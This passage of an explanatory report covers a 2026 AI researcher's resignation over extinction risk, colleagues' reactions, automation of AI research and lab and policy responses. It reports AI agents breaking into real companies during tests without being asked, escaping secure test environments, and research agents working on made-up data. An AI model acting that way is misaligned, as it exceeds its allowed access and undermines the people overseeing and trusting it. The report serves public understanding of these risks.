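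Speaking at Stanford University ten days earlier, he had also claimed that the labs "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees don't leave en masse. But both companies had gone beyond lip service that summer by pausing some of their work, and OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks. He may well be right that fear of losing staff is one of their motives.

### The colleagues who agreed with him

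Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied to Coxon the same night. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and, Nolan reports, was not clearly on track to get one. He thought the risk from current models was low.

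Hubinger's figure doesn't quite support Coxon's date. Coxon wrote about the end of this decade, a little over four years away, while Hubinger was looking ten years ahead. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger said "more than" 10% and may not think the risk is spread evenly, so he could still agree with Coxon about the date.

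Two other Anthropic safety researchers also backed Coxon. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only ways to "nudge" them towards better behavior.

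This is good evidence that Coxon did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence about AI developers as a whole, because Hubinger, Marks and Benton all worked on safety. Nolan mentions a broader 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of it. So the fear is common outside safety teams. But the survey question did not set a ten-year limit, and someone who sees a 10% risk over a century is much less alarmed than Hubinger.

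Anthropic said very little. It did not immediately answer the Associated Press and did not respond to Scientific American. Huamani reports that, not long before the resignation, the company had said it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The public heard instead from Anthropic's employees, including Hubinger, whose post Hall says no public relations team would have approved.

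Some readers were more disturbed by the replies than by the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found it shocking that a senior employee could say such a thing about his own company's technology. Marks had already said that companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. That explains their behavior, but someone outside the company who never agreed to a 10% risk of death may not find it much of an excuse.

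Newport, a computer scientist, also remembered hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was only months from runaway self-improvement. Three years later, that had not happened. This is a good reason to distrust the dates insiders predict, including Coxon's, though it doesn't count against his report of what his colleagues fear.

### What leaving cost him

Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their first shares vest, and Coxon left two months short of that. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. According to reports published before he resigned, the company might list on the stock market in October at a value approaching $2 trillion, so he must have known the shares could be worth a lot.

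Anthropic went public on 19 November, at about the time Coxon's first shares would have vested. It ended its first day of trading worth about $1.3 trillion, and most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). Coxon spent the day outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, where protesters were calling for a ban on AI that builds the next AI.

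Sceptics often suspect that talk of all-powerful AI is advertising. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, so he could not profit from talking up their price, but he still owned shares in OpenAI and stood to gain if it became more valuable. However, he had also accused OpenAI of irresponsibility and called for a slowdown, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote the company.

At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon why he didn't give the shares up. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered. "I agree, it's blood money." NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he said he would donate it if he thought for a moment that doing so would change anything. Reich suggested that it would give him more moral credibility. Coxon agreed and added that Reich could also stop asking the question.

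People on social media ridiculed him, and a few days later he changed his mind. He told the news agency AFP that he had committed to giving all the proceeds of his shares to AI safety organisations. He had not yet said which ones, how many shares he held or what they were worth. The organisations may have to wait for the money until he can sell, perhaps after OpenAI goes public, which it plans to do in 2027. He might be able to donate the shares themselves sooner. Field (2025) reported in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* that in November 2025 OpenAI told current and former staff that those with eligible shares could donate them to charity.

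If Coxon keeps his promise, the organisations he chooses will profit from OpenAI's success instead of him, since their donation grows with OpenAI's value. He also hopes to work for a nonprofit, so it will matter whether his future employer is one of the recipients. Because he made the pledge under public pressure, it is weaker evidence of his motives in September than his decision to leave Anthropic before his shares vested.

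### Why so many people saw it

Other people had resigned with similar warnings and reached far fewer readers. Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI in May 2024, and roughly 1 million in the first 48 hours for a post by Mrinank Sharma. Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Coxon's posts passed 100 million views overnight. That figure doesn't measure support, since one person can account for several views and people also look at posts they think are ridiculous.

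There is little evidence that Coxon's job made much difference to the attention his resignation received. It may have helped that he had trained the models, while Leike and Sharma had worked on making them safe, so nobody could say that he was paid to worry. But many readers probably don't know what pretraining is, and "Pacing the Frontier" drew less attention in July, although its signatories included Anthropic's head of pretraining and OpenAI's chief scientist.

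More evidence supports the timing explanation. Leike and Sharma wrote before AI agents had broken into real companies. Coxon wrote after a summer of such incidents, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against the data centres that AI companies are building. Polls in February and March 2026 were the first to show a majority opposed. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing.

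These polls show that Coxon had a more receptive audience than Leike. They don't show that the people who disliked data centres were the ones who shared his posts, and many of them had other worries, since 77% in the same survey were concerned about electricity prices. Sharma's post also weakens this explanation, because it reached only about a million views even though he resigned just as public opinion was turning.

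Coxon's wording was plainer than most. Leike complained about "safety culture and processes", which sounds like an internal management dispute, and the July signatories wrote of an "option to buy time". Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone and gave a date, which anyone could understand and repeat. This probably helped the warning spread, but that is a guess, and Sharma's warning about a world in peril wasn't technical either.

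A company can easily dismiss a warning from an employee who has just quit, but that is much harder when a senior colleague who still works there publicly agrees within hours, as Hubinger did. Axios led its report with three Anthropic researchers, not just Coxon, and Lichtenberg lists the colleagues' agreement first among the concrete differences from earlier cases. But some colleagues may have spoken up because the post was already spreading, so their agreement could be partly a result of its success.

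Coxon's decision to give up his Anthropic shares is a popular part of the story, but it cannot explain why his posts first spread. He revealed it in an interview on Wednesday, after the posts had passed 100 million views.

Luck probably also played a part. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of the "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. Small accidents, such as who shares a post first, can decide which of several similar warnings spreads widely. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is no reason to believe him more than Leike or Sharma.

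Separating these explanations would require data on who shared the posts and when, including whether sharing jumped after Hubinger replied. Comparing three resignations can't settle the question, because they differ in too many ways. The colleagues' agreement and the timing have the best support so far, because both clearly distinguish this case from the earlier ones.

### The security experts' objection

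Computer-security experts interpreted the summer's events differently. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Scientific American that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". Software got into systems it should not have touched, a problem people have spent decades learning to handle. He argued that if that is the immediate risk, better security may be the most achievable place to start. He would not predict the future and admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

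This is a strong point about the incidents themselves. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests mistakenly left connected to the internet, and the company blamed its operations more than its models. The need to isolate test environments properly doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence.

But Anthropic changed its emphasis in the week Coxon resigned, after finding a fourth incident. According to Hall's summary, it now said that faulty test setups had made the break-ins possible, but that the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to go ahead. Marks, too, stressed that the models had broken into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this". An ordinary hacking tool does what its user wants, but if a model itself decides to break in, better security solves only part of the problem.

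Some security experts are also less confident that the old methods will be enough. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, pointed out that defenders developed them against human attackers. She worried about thousands of agents working together, and thought that a motivated and clever enough group of them would eventually "figure out a way".

Coxon and Dinaburg mostly disagree about how far to extrapolate. Dinaburg describes systems that people can still detect and contain, as Hugging Face did in July, while Coxon means later systems that might be better at breaking in than people are at keeping them out. The incidents show that present models sometimes ignore limits, which Coxon's prediction requires, but they don't show that future models will be impossible to contain. A lab that took Coxon seriously would want most of the protections that Dinaburg recommends. The two would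 still disagree about whether to slow the training of stronger models until those protections are ready.

A reporter at Fortune complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon had addressed his main appeal to other lab researchers, asking whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions", but he did not specify the conditions. He testified before the New York City Council in October. By November he was saying that he wanted Anthropic to refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement and that he thought only political action would slow the companies down. He told AFP that ordinary users could go on using chatbots but should think about where the technology is heading and perhaps get involved in politics.

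### Safety researchers who left in the same weeks

Joe Benton left Anthropic in the same weeks as Coxon, and two other safety researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, also quit jobs at AI labs. Coxon's departure was unusual partly because it came so early. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked for years and presumably received their shares.

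Leaving also has a different effect when a safety researcher does it, because the lab loses someone who was trying to keep its models under control rather than a pretraining researcher who was making them stronger. A safety researcher who thinks the danger is urgent may reasonably hesitate to quit. Coxon could have stopped working on capabilities without leaving Anthropic by moving to safety research there, and he has wondered whether he should have. "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving," he said at Stanford. He was not convinced that he would have had less influence by staying, and he did not rule out going back to a lab.

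Ten days later he seemed to have moved away from that idea. He told AFP that he would ideally do safety research but thought there was "not enough time", because slowing the companies down was now "a political problem".

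## Why the concern arises and why many keep it private

Coxon gave up more than most of those who warned before him and had less power than many of them to change his employer's plans. The table compares his case with the six earlier ones.

| Case | Role | Channel | Main worry | Request | Personal cost | Employer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, 2020–2021 | Builders of GPT-3, with policy and safety staff | Left to start a rival lab | OpenAI's care with powerful AI | None; they set out to do better themselves | Their OpenAI jobs, though they gained a company | Kept building larger models |
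| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | Neural-network pioneer at Google | Interviews after leaving | AI taking control from people | More safety research, later a slowdown | Small | No public quarrel |
| Ilya Sutskever, 2023–2024 | OpenAI's chief scientist and a director | Board vote, later exit | Altman's honesty | Altman's removal | His board seat | Altman returned within five days |
| "Right to Warn", 2024 | Mostly safety and governance staff | Open letter | Staff unable to report risks | Protection for critics | Kokotajlo had risked his vested shares | OpenAI adopted a policy on raising concerns |
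| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Over 1,100 staff, including chief scientists | Open letter | Automated research outrunning control | Government help with tools for pacing | Low, because so many signed | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Pachocki, Clark and Selsam, September 2026 | Two research leaders and a pretraining researcher at OpenAI | Public statements while employed | Pace and loss of control | Enforced safety standards (Pachocki) | None known | All three kept their jobs |
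| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Junior pretraining researcher at Anthropic | Resignation and posts on X | Extinction | Government action or a joint slowdown | Unvested shares | A defence of its safeguards |

Senior people have generally faced milder consequences for speaking out. Pachocki could publish on OpenAI's own website, while Coxon had to leave before many people would listen to him. Sutskever is the exception, because he tried to remove his chief executive rather than persuade him.

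Until 2024 most dissenters wanted something from a company, such as a new leader or fairer contracts. By 2026 most wanted governments to act, because they no longer believed one lab could slow down alone. Labs have found it easier to welcome calls for government action than to answer accusations. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a letter to the US government, but when Coxon accused Anthropic directly, a spokesperson replied that its models had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*.

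Apart from Sutskever, whose complaint was about Altman, these people mainly worried about systems that nobody had built yet. They had to judge those systems from trends, which lab staff see first.

### Seeing stronger models early

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, so its staff knew what the model could do before the public did. People who go through this several times may stop believing that progress is about to stall. A former lab researcher interviewed in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said that staff remember how weak the models were two and four years earlier, as well as the arguments that progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false".

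That experience can worry people who were not worried before. Aidan Clark of OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). He wasn't sure of the answer. Coxon, who was much surer, still accepted that models might suddenly stop getting smarter, but wrote, "They haven't so far." Past predictions of a halt have failed, which is a reasonable basis for expecting more progress next year but doesn't prove that the next such prediction will be wrong.

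Outsiders may fall further behind if labs stop selling their best models. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected labs to keep to themselves any models that could do AI research, and four expected a public release. Selling such a model would help competitors and take up chips the lab could use for its own research. A startup founder disagreed, arguing that labs have to show investors growing revenue. So far he has been at least partly right. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to customers in November 2026, on the same day it reported how much of its research AI agents were doing.

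### Watching agents take over their work

OpenAI has published two reports on this. In the first, *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose what to study and which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

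The second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November. The table combines figures from both reports.

| Measure at OpenAI | Change in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents complete alone | 23% in March, 46% in October | Researchers may now choose more suitable tasks |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents complete alone | 13% in March, 35% in October | The same |
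| Agent running time per researcher per day | 0.5 eight-hour days in May, 5.7 in October | Counts time, not results |
| The median researcher's daily use of agents | Over $600 in mid-August, $2,400 in October | Uses OpenAI's list prices, not the value of the work |

The success rates come closest to measuring useful work, but they are estimates. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The company also warned that some of the improvement might come from changes in the tasks researchers give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

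The success rate could depend heavily on which jobs researchers give the agents. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If researchers give agents equal numbers of each, the success rate is 52%. If researchers then learn to give them three monitoring jobs for every coding job, it rises to almost 66%, even though the agents haven't improved. The choice of jobs could also hide some of the agents' improvement, since OpenAI found that researchers were handing over longer and more complex tasks.

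Some work that appears finished also contains mistakes that people have to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes. An agent that completes a task in minutes saves little time if a researcher then spends the afternoon checking the work.

### Why more agent work does not mean equally faster research

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that its 3.1 agent workdays for every human one produce 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher did reach a record in August, but OpenAI also had many more chips than the year before, so the agents can't take all the credit.

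The work that agents can't do also limits how much they help. Suppose they take over a fraction f of the work and do it s times as fast as people. If people still do the rest at their old speed, and each part has to wait for the other, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

If agents take over half the work and do it ten times as fast, a project that took 100 days would take 55, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even infinitely fast agents could only double the speed, because people would still need 50 days for their half. OpenAI similarly says that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and hold back progress.

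The best check is whether models are improving faster. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of what models can do. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17% faster, although the two versions and periods don't match exactly. The elevenfold rise in agents' running time is a much larger change, but much of it came after May, probably too late to show in most of the models the index covers.

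Agents have also done badly when left alone with an open question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test by a Princeton team including Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz and Stephan Rabanser. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their research questions, then gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The papers' writers reviewed the results.

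The authors rejected both papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them after testing them on poor or made-up data. When their own AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing course, and they left more than half their budget for AI use unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, these agents lacked good judgment, which OpenAI's researchers also think is an area where people do better.

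Pretraining researchers may be the first to lose that advantage. They told OpenAI that people had come up with all the central ideas they could name for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his own idea had started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea for both models, Infobae reports.

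One pretraining researcher thought he was still better at telling which ideas were worth trying, but had no confidence that this would last. Coxon, Selsam and Anthropic's Nicholas Joseph all worked on pretraining, so they may have felt the change earlier than most. This is only a guess about Coxon and Selsam, but Joseph had described something like it in July.

These figures help explain why researchers are alarmed, but they are weaker support for predicting a date. A researcher whose agents could do an eighth of her half-day tasks in March and a third in October has good reason to wonder about next year. However, her lab's models are not yet improving several times faster.

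### Feeling the competition

Lab staff also see how a rival's progress changes their own lab's plans. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI had to drop "dead weight like Sora", its video generator, because Anthropic "was going for the jugular". This is his interpretation, and neither company has confirmed it.

According to TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje*, he told CNN that people in the industry would like an international body to require a reasonable pace, but that without one they feel forced to race. Huo (2026) reported in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* that researchers interviewed by NPR also thought the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind. They describe the game in which each lab races because it expects the other to.

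Competition makes researchers more worried about a given model. A researcher who thinks a danger will take three years to fix can stay fairly calm if her lab is willing to wait that long. If she expects the lab to wait only three weeks because a rival is close behind, she has reason to be frightened, even if she has learned nothing new about the danger.

How frightened she should be then depends on whether the race can stop. Slashdot reports that Coxon disagreed with Anthropic's leaders about whether China and the United States could ever negotiate an alternative to the race. Working at the most careful lab may be the best choice available if they can't, but if they can, that lab may be making an agreement harder to reach by speeding up.

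### What researchers say in interviews

The best comparison of lab staff with academics comes from 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025. Seven of the interviewees worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI might automate AI research, what could go wrong and what anyone should do about it.

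Twenty of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen worried that it would make every other AI risk worse, and 17 worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. But 16 also doubted on technical grounds that progress would become explosive, for example because labs would run short of chips. These views are compatible, since a person can think explosive progress fairly unlikely and still consider it the worst risk.

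Severin Field wrote in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) that researchers at top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than any other. Unemployment does not seem to be the main fear, since only six of the 25 interviews mentioned people losing their jobs or becoming irrelevant.

Most frontier lab staff saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. All the lab staff said that colleagues regularly discussed self-improving AI and that their leaders encouraged it. Academics, by contrast, said that decades of broken promises had made their field sceptical, and one feared that raising the subject would mean being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

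These numbers can't show what researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 86% did not take part. They found seven of their interviewees by searching for papers on topics such as the "intelligence explosion", eight through related workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who dismiss the idea had little reason to spend an hour discussing it. One person devised the categories for the answers, and Anthropic's Claude sorted some of the interviewees into them. The contrast between labs and universities is more convincing than the total of 20, because people on both sides described it, but it still rests on a handful of interviews.

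The AI Impacts survey showed that a wider group of researchers is also worried. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median answer as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". That slightly overstates the result, because the question also covered disasters short of extinction.

### Worries that came with the staff

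Some lab staff were afraid before they saw any secret results. Anthropic's founders started the company because they were worried, and it has attracted people like Coxon who wanted to work at a careful company. Interviewees told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier labs.

Self-selection could by itself produce most of the difference in concern between labs and universities. Suppose one AI researcher in ten is seriously worried about losing control of AI, and worried researchers are three times as likely as others to join a certain lab. A quarter of its staff will then be worried on their first day. A journalist who later finds that they are two and a half times as likely to be worried as researchers elsewhere might conclude that they have seen something terrible at the lab, even though the difference existed before they joined.

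Recruitment can't explain why some researchers changed their minds. Hinton spent decades in the field before he became alarmed. Selsam had expected language models to be limited and harmless, and Clark began to doubt the pace only after he had become a vice president of research. These cases are better evidence that something in the work is alarming than a survey of a lab's staff would be, because a survey would also include people who arrived worried. A lab could distinguish the two groups by asking new employees about their fears when they join and again two years later.

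Sceptics among the interviewees offered another explanation: labs depend on investors, so they have a reason to exaggerate what their models can do. Staff who hear such claims every day may come to believe them. This could make people overconfident about rapid progress, but it doesn't explain as well why they would expect that progress to kill them.

### How much concern stays private

Like Coxon, an unnamed researcher who had recently left an AI company reported fear behind the scenes. The researcher told CNN that the subject was common at parties in Silicon Valley, and that a majority of people there "would say there's some chance of it killing everyone", according to Slashdot. Almost anyone who thinks about AI could say that, even someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand.

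At a conference in the summer of 2026, The Information noticed anxiety in several discussions, and researchers asked OpenAI's Mark Chen how close the company was to self-improving AI. All this makes private worry look common, but we can't tell how common, because worried people are more likely to raise the subject and journalists are more likely to quote them.

The clearest measure of private concern is the 267 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" anonymously on its first day, even though its request was mild. Nobody can count the worried people who did not sign, and many of those who stay silent are probably not worried.

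### Shares, secrets and loyalty

Money is the most obvious reason for silence. A researcher who leaves early loses her unvested shares, and one who stays and speaks out may fear losing them along with her job. But Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% higher chance of surviving, and he expected many colleagues to feel the same.

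No individual can make that trade alone, however sincerely she offers it. Suppose that 1,000 employees speaking out together would raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. Each would contribute a thousandth of a point on average, but would bear all of her own loss. She might accept that loss if she knew the other 999 would join her, but she can't know that. This is one reason a collective letter attracts people who would never resign alone.

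Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 offers a partial test of whether money keeps people quiet. If it does, more of the company's staff should speak out once they have sold their shares. If they don't, other causes probably matter more, or the staff were less worried than Coxon believed.

Contracts restrict researchers less in giving opinions than in revealing details, especially since OpenAI dropped its threat to take back the shares of former staff who criticised it. A researcher can say she is frightened, but usually not which test result frightened her. Her warning then sounds vague and may not seem worth the trouble it would cause her. Field and colleagues kept their interviewees anonymous by default and let them review their quotes before publication, which may have led to franker answers than a reporter would get.

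A loyal employee may often raise concerns inside the company and still say nothing in public. One lab researcher said he was impressed that his leaders raised such concerns themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. He had less reason to go to a newspaper than someone whose manager refused to listen. But a company can discuss a danger openly for years without slowing down, and its staff may mistake the discussion for action.

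### If I don't, somebody else will

Hinton called this "the normal excuse", and many people in the labs still rely on it. Even Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind in 2026, accepts part of it. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic should each slow down, but in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* he asked how soon a company that saw no need to slow down would catch up if both stopped altogether. He named Meta, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's company as candidates. He concludes that the United States and China have to coordinate, which requires people to argue for it in public.

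The belief is therefore a better excuse for staying than for keeping quiet. A lab can replace a researcher who resigns, but if she stays and speaks out, there is no vacancy to fill unless the lab dismisses her. The belief justifies silence only if she would lose her job or her managers' trust by speaking. The three OpenAI researchers who spoke in September kept their jobs, but two of them were senior, and a junior researcher could reasonably expect less patience.

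### Sounding like a crank or a salesman

Academics and lab staff risk embarrassment in front of different people. An academic who talks about an intelligence explosion may lose the respect of colleagues, and one interviewee mentioned losing funding. A lab researcher can discuss it over lunch, but may sound absurd to her family, a reporter or a senator. If Coxon is right, senior staff use milder words in public to avoid this. Listeners then hear about "risks" and "challenges" and assume the speaker is only mildly concerned.

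People often dismiss strong warnings as marketing, as Ghaffary (2026) noted in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", yet both continue to build AI. An ordinary employee who repeats such a figure may seem to be promoting the company's products. Thomas tried to counter that suspicion by insisting that he and his colleagues were "actually just" scared and that it was "not galaxy brained marketing".

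Fear of seeming unserious should weaken as more people speak, because each new speaker makes the next one look less odd. This may partly explain why dozens of people in the industry publicly supported Coxon within days. Pressure from money and contracts doesn't weaken in the same way, so the quick support would be harder to explain if that pressure were the main cause of silence.

### Will researchers still have bargaining power?

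Researchers who do speak up can put pressure on their lab, even though they have no vote on its plans. In a 2020 paper on activism by the AI community, Haydn Belfield traced much of this power to scarce talent, since companies compete for a small number of skilled people and can't easily replace those who leave. The clearest example is the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, when almost all the staff threatened to leave and the board gave way within days.

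Most protests are much weaker. Before Turner left DeepMind, he got more than 250 employees to sign a petition about a Pentagon deal and sent the lab's leaders a 25-page alternative, according to reports cited by NDTV. Google signed the deal anyway, and in Turner's view it lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Scarce skills give staff power only when enough of them are prepared to withdraw their work, but the signatories were a small part of the workforce and a petition is not a threat to leave.

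Staff now fear that automation will take away even that power. Slashdot reports that the researcher who had recently left an AI company told CNN self-improving AI might "substantially reduce staff's bargaining power", because models could replace many of them. Others at the labs told CNN that this was part of why they felt they had to act now.

OpenAI has published survey results that support them. It asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of the team's computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, so the researchers may have overstated what they would give up. But managers who believed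 the answers would worry less about a walkout.

How much work a lab loses when researchers leave depends on whether its agents still need them. At the ratio OpenAI reported in August, agents do 310 workdays of work for every 100 human ones. A lab with 100 researchers would then get 410 workdays of work each day, on the generous assumption that an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's. If 40 researchers left and their agents carried on without them, the lab would lose 40 of those 410 workdays, or about 10%. If each researcher's agents stopped when she left, because nobody else knew what to ask them or could tell when they were wrong, it would lose 40%.

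In 2026 the second case probably better described difficult research. People chose the problems, corrected the agents and supplied most of the important ideas. Partial automation may even strengthen the few researchers with the best judgment for a while, because each would direct far more work and the rest of the lab would have to wait for their decisions. It would do little for colleagues whose main skill was writing code. Power would move from the hundreds of people who can sign a letter to a small group that a company could more easily promote, persuade or pay.

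Full automation would remove that group's power too. One professor told Field and colleagues that when people become the bottleneck, companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means". OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. By then, a researcher who waits for her shares to vest before speaking up may have much less influence.

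## What the warnings changed in companies, law and public opinion

In the second half of 2026, AI companies paused some of their training, let outside evaluators into their offices and signed an accord with President Trump. American voters gave Democrats control of Congress. These changes followed public warnings from AI researchers, but they also followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies, and the break-ins alone could explain much of what changed.

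The table sorts the claimed effects by how well the evidence ties them to a warning. An effect is traced if the warning came first and the people behind the change visibly used it. It is plausible if the warning came first and favored the same change, but other causes explain the change about as well. It is unsupported if the change was already under way, or if little besides timing connects it to the warning.

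| Change in 2026 | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Unsupported | They followed escapes by its own agents |
| OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Plausible | Its chief scientist had urged caution, but the model itself raised concerns |
| Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Plausible | It came days after two warnings, but he already held similar views |
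| Evaluators inside the labs | Plausible | They followed Amodei's essay, but a trial had already begun |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | Plausible | Senior staff had signed the July letter, but Anthropic had other reasons |
| Paul Christiano joining OpenAI's board | Unsupported | He had his own reasons |
| Dan Selsam's words in Senate testimony | Traced | Daniel Kokotajlo quoted them |
| Jacob Coxon's testimony in New York | Traced | He repeated his warning to the council |
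| New AI bills | Plausible | Lawmakers cited both experts and incidents |
| Antitrust suit against four labs | Traced | The plaintiffs cite the July letter |
| White House accord | Plausible | It resembles part of Amodei's proposal |
| US–China dialogue | Unsupported | Little besides timing connects it to the warnings |
| Majority support for slower AI | Unsupported | It is years older than the 2026 warnings |

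### Paused training and a cancelled release

Security incidents clearly prompted OpenAI's pauses. The company stopped some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and in August it announced a two-week halt to part of its work. Both steps came before Pachocki, Selsam and Coxon spoke out. In late September OpenAI paused training again because, Fortune reported, its agents had escaped from another secure test environment.

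The company had more choice about GPT-6.1 Astra. It cancelled the model's October release over safety concerns, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). Worries about that one model are enough to explain the decision, although Pachocki had publicly hoped for voluntary slowdowns earlier that month and, as chief scientist, was well placed to argue for one. OpenAI soon offered customers a replacement, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

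Anthropic's latest delay is harder to attribute to an incident. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. He said no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and is moving more than 100 others.

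Some of Anthropic's most senior capabilities researchers had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and one Anthropic signatory had asked the industry to put more of its effort into safety. But Amodei presented the delay as the company's own initiative. Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June, before any of the year's best-known warnings, so it had already been cautious without them.

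Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market filing of 26 October. It also kept selling new models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which came out ten days before the listing. These are fair points about the delay's size and verification, but they don't show that it was invented. Tech Trenches accepts that something probably moved, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

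### How a waiting period limits self-improvement

Anthropic has also adopted a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement. When it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

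The comparison is apt because a fixed wait matters more as the feedback loop speeds up. Suppose each model needs 120 days to help build its successor. A 60-day wait lengthens that cycle by half, to 180 days. If automation later cuts the 120 days to 10, the same wait makes the cycle seven times as long, at 70 days. However good the models become, a lab that has to wait 60 days each time can't produce more than about six generations a year. The rule would in effect impose the minimum "generation time" that Ord thought would keep growth from becoming infinite.

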